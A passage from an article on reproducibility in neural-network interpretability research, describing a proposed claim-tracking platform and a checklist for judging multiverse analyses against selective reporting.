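They also want software that records which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the software would mark the claims that rely on it as doubtful and alert the people who follow those claims. Lin and Liu's audit suggests this would be laborious at first, since someone would have to work out assumptions the original papers never listed.

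The platform is only a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no user base yet. They hope to attract reviewers by giving them a public record of their work, but checking other people's results currently brings little prestige. Even a successful platform would have trouble detecting unreported runs if teams shared only their final code. Requiring teams to share their full run logs would address selective reporting more directly, though a team could still run its first experiments elsewhere.

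### A checklist for judging a reported multiverse

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A team could satisfy most of the items below with a badly chosen claim. A failed item is more informative because it shows a specific way the result could mislead.

| Question for the reader | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Did the team register the axes, levels and summary rule before the main runs, and disclose its earlier trials? | Searching first, then registering the analysis that worked |
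| Does the paper account for every level the team ran, including those it dropped? | Raising agreement from 58 to 88 percent by leaving out one template |
| Did the team commit to publishing the multiverse whatever the result? | Publishing only favourable multiverses |
| Would a critic of the claim accept the list of specifications? | Opposite conclusions from the same data, as with Orben and Twenge |
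| Does the paper show results for each important subgroup as well as the median? | A median near zero that hides a strong effect in one group |
| Did the team run the same specifications on a network with random weights, if the claim is about something learned? | Finding structure in a network that has learned nothing |
| Does the paper state the assumptions behind its causal claim and test at least one in a different way? | A patching result that an unrelated direction also produces |
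| Do the stability figures cover changes of method as well as new prompts? | A hand-picked method that looks stable because only the prompts varied |
| Has anyone outside the team analysed the same behaviour with a method of their own choosing? | An explanation that the first team never considered |
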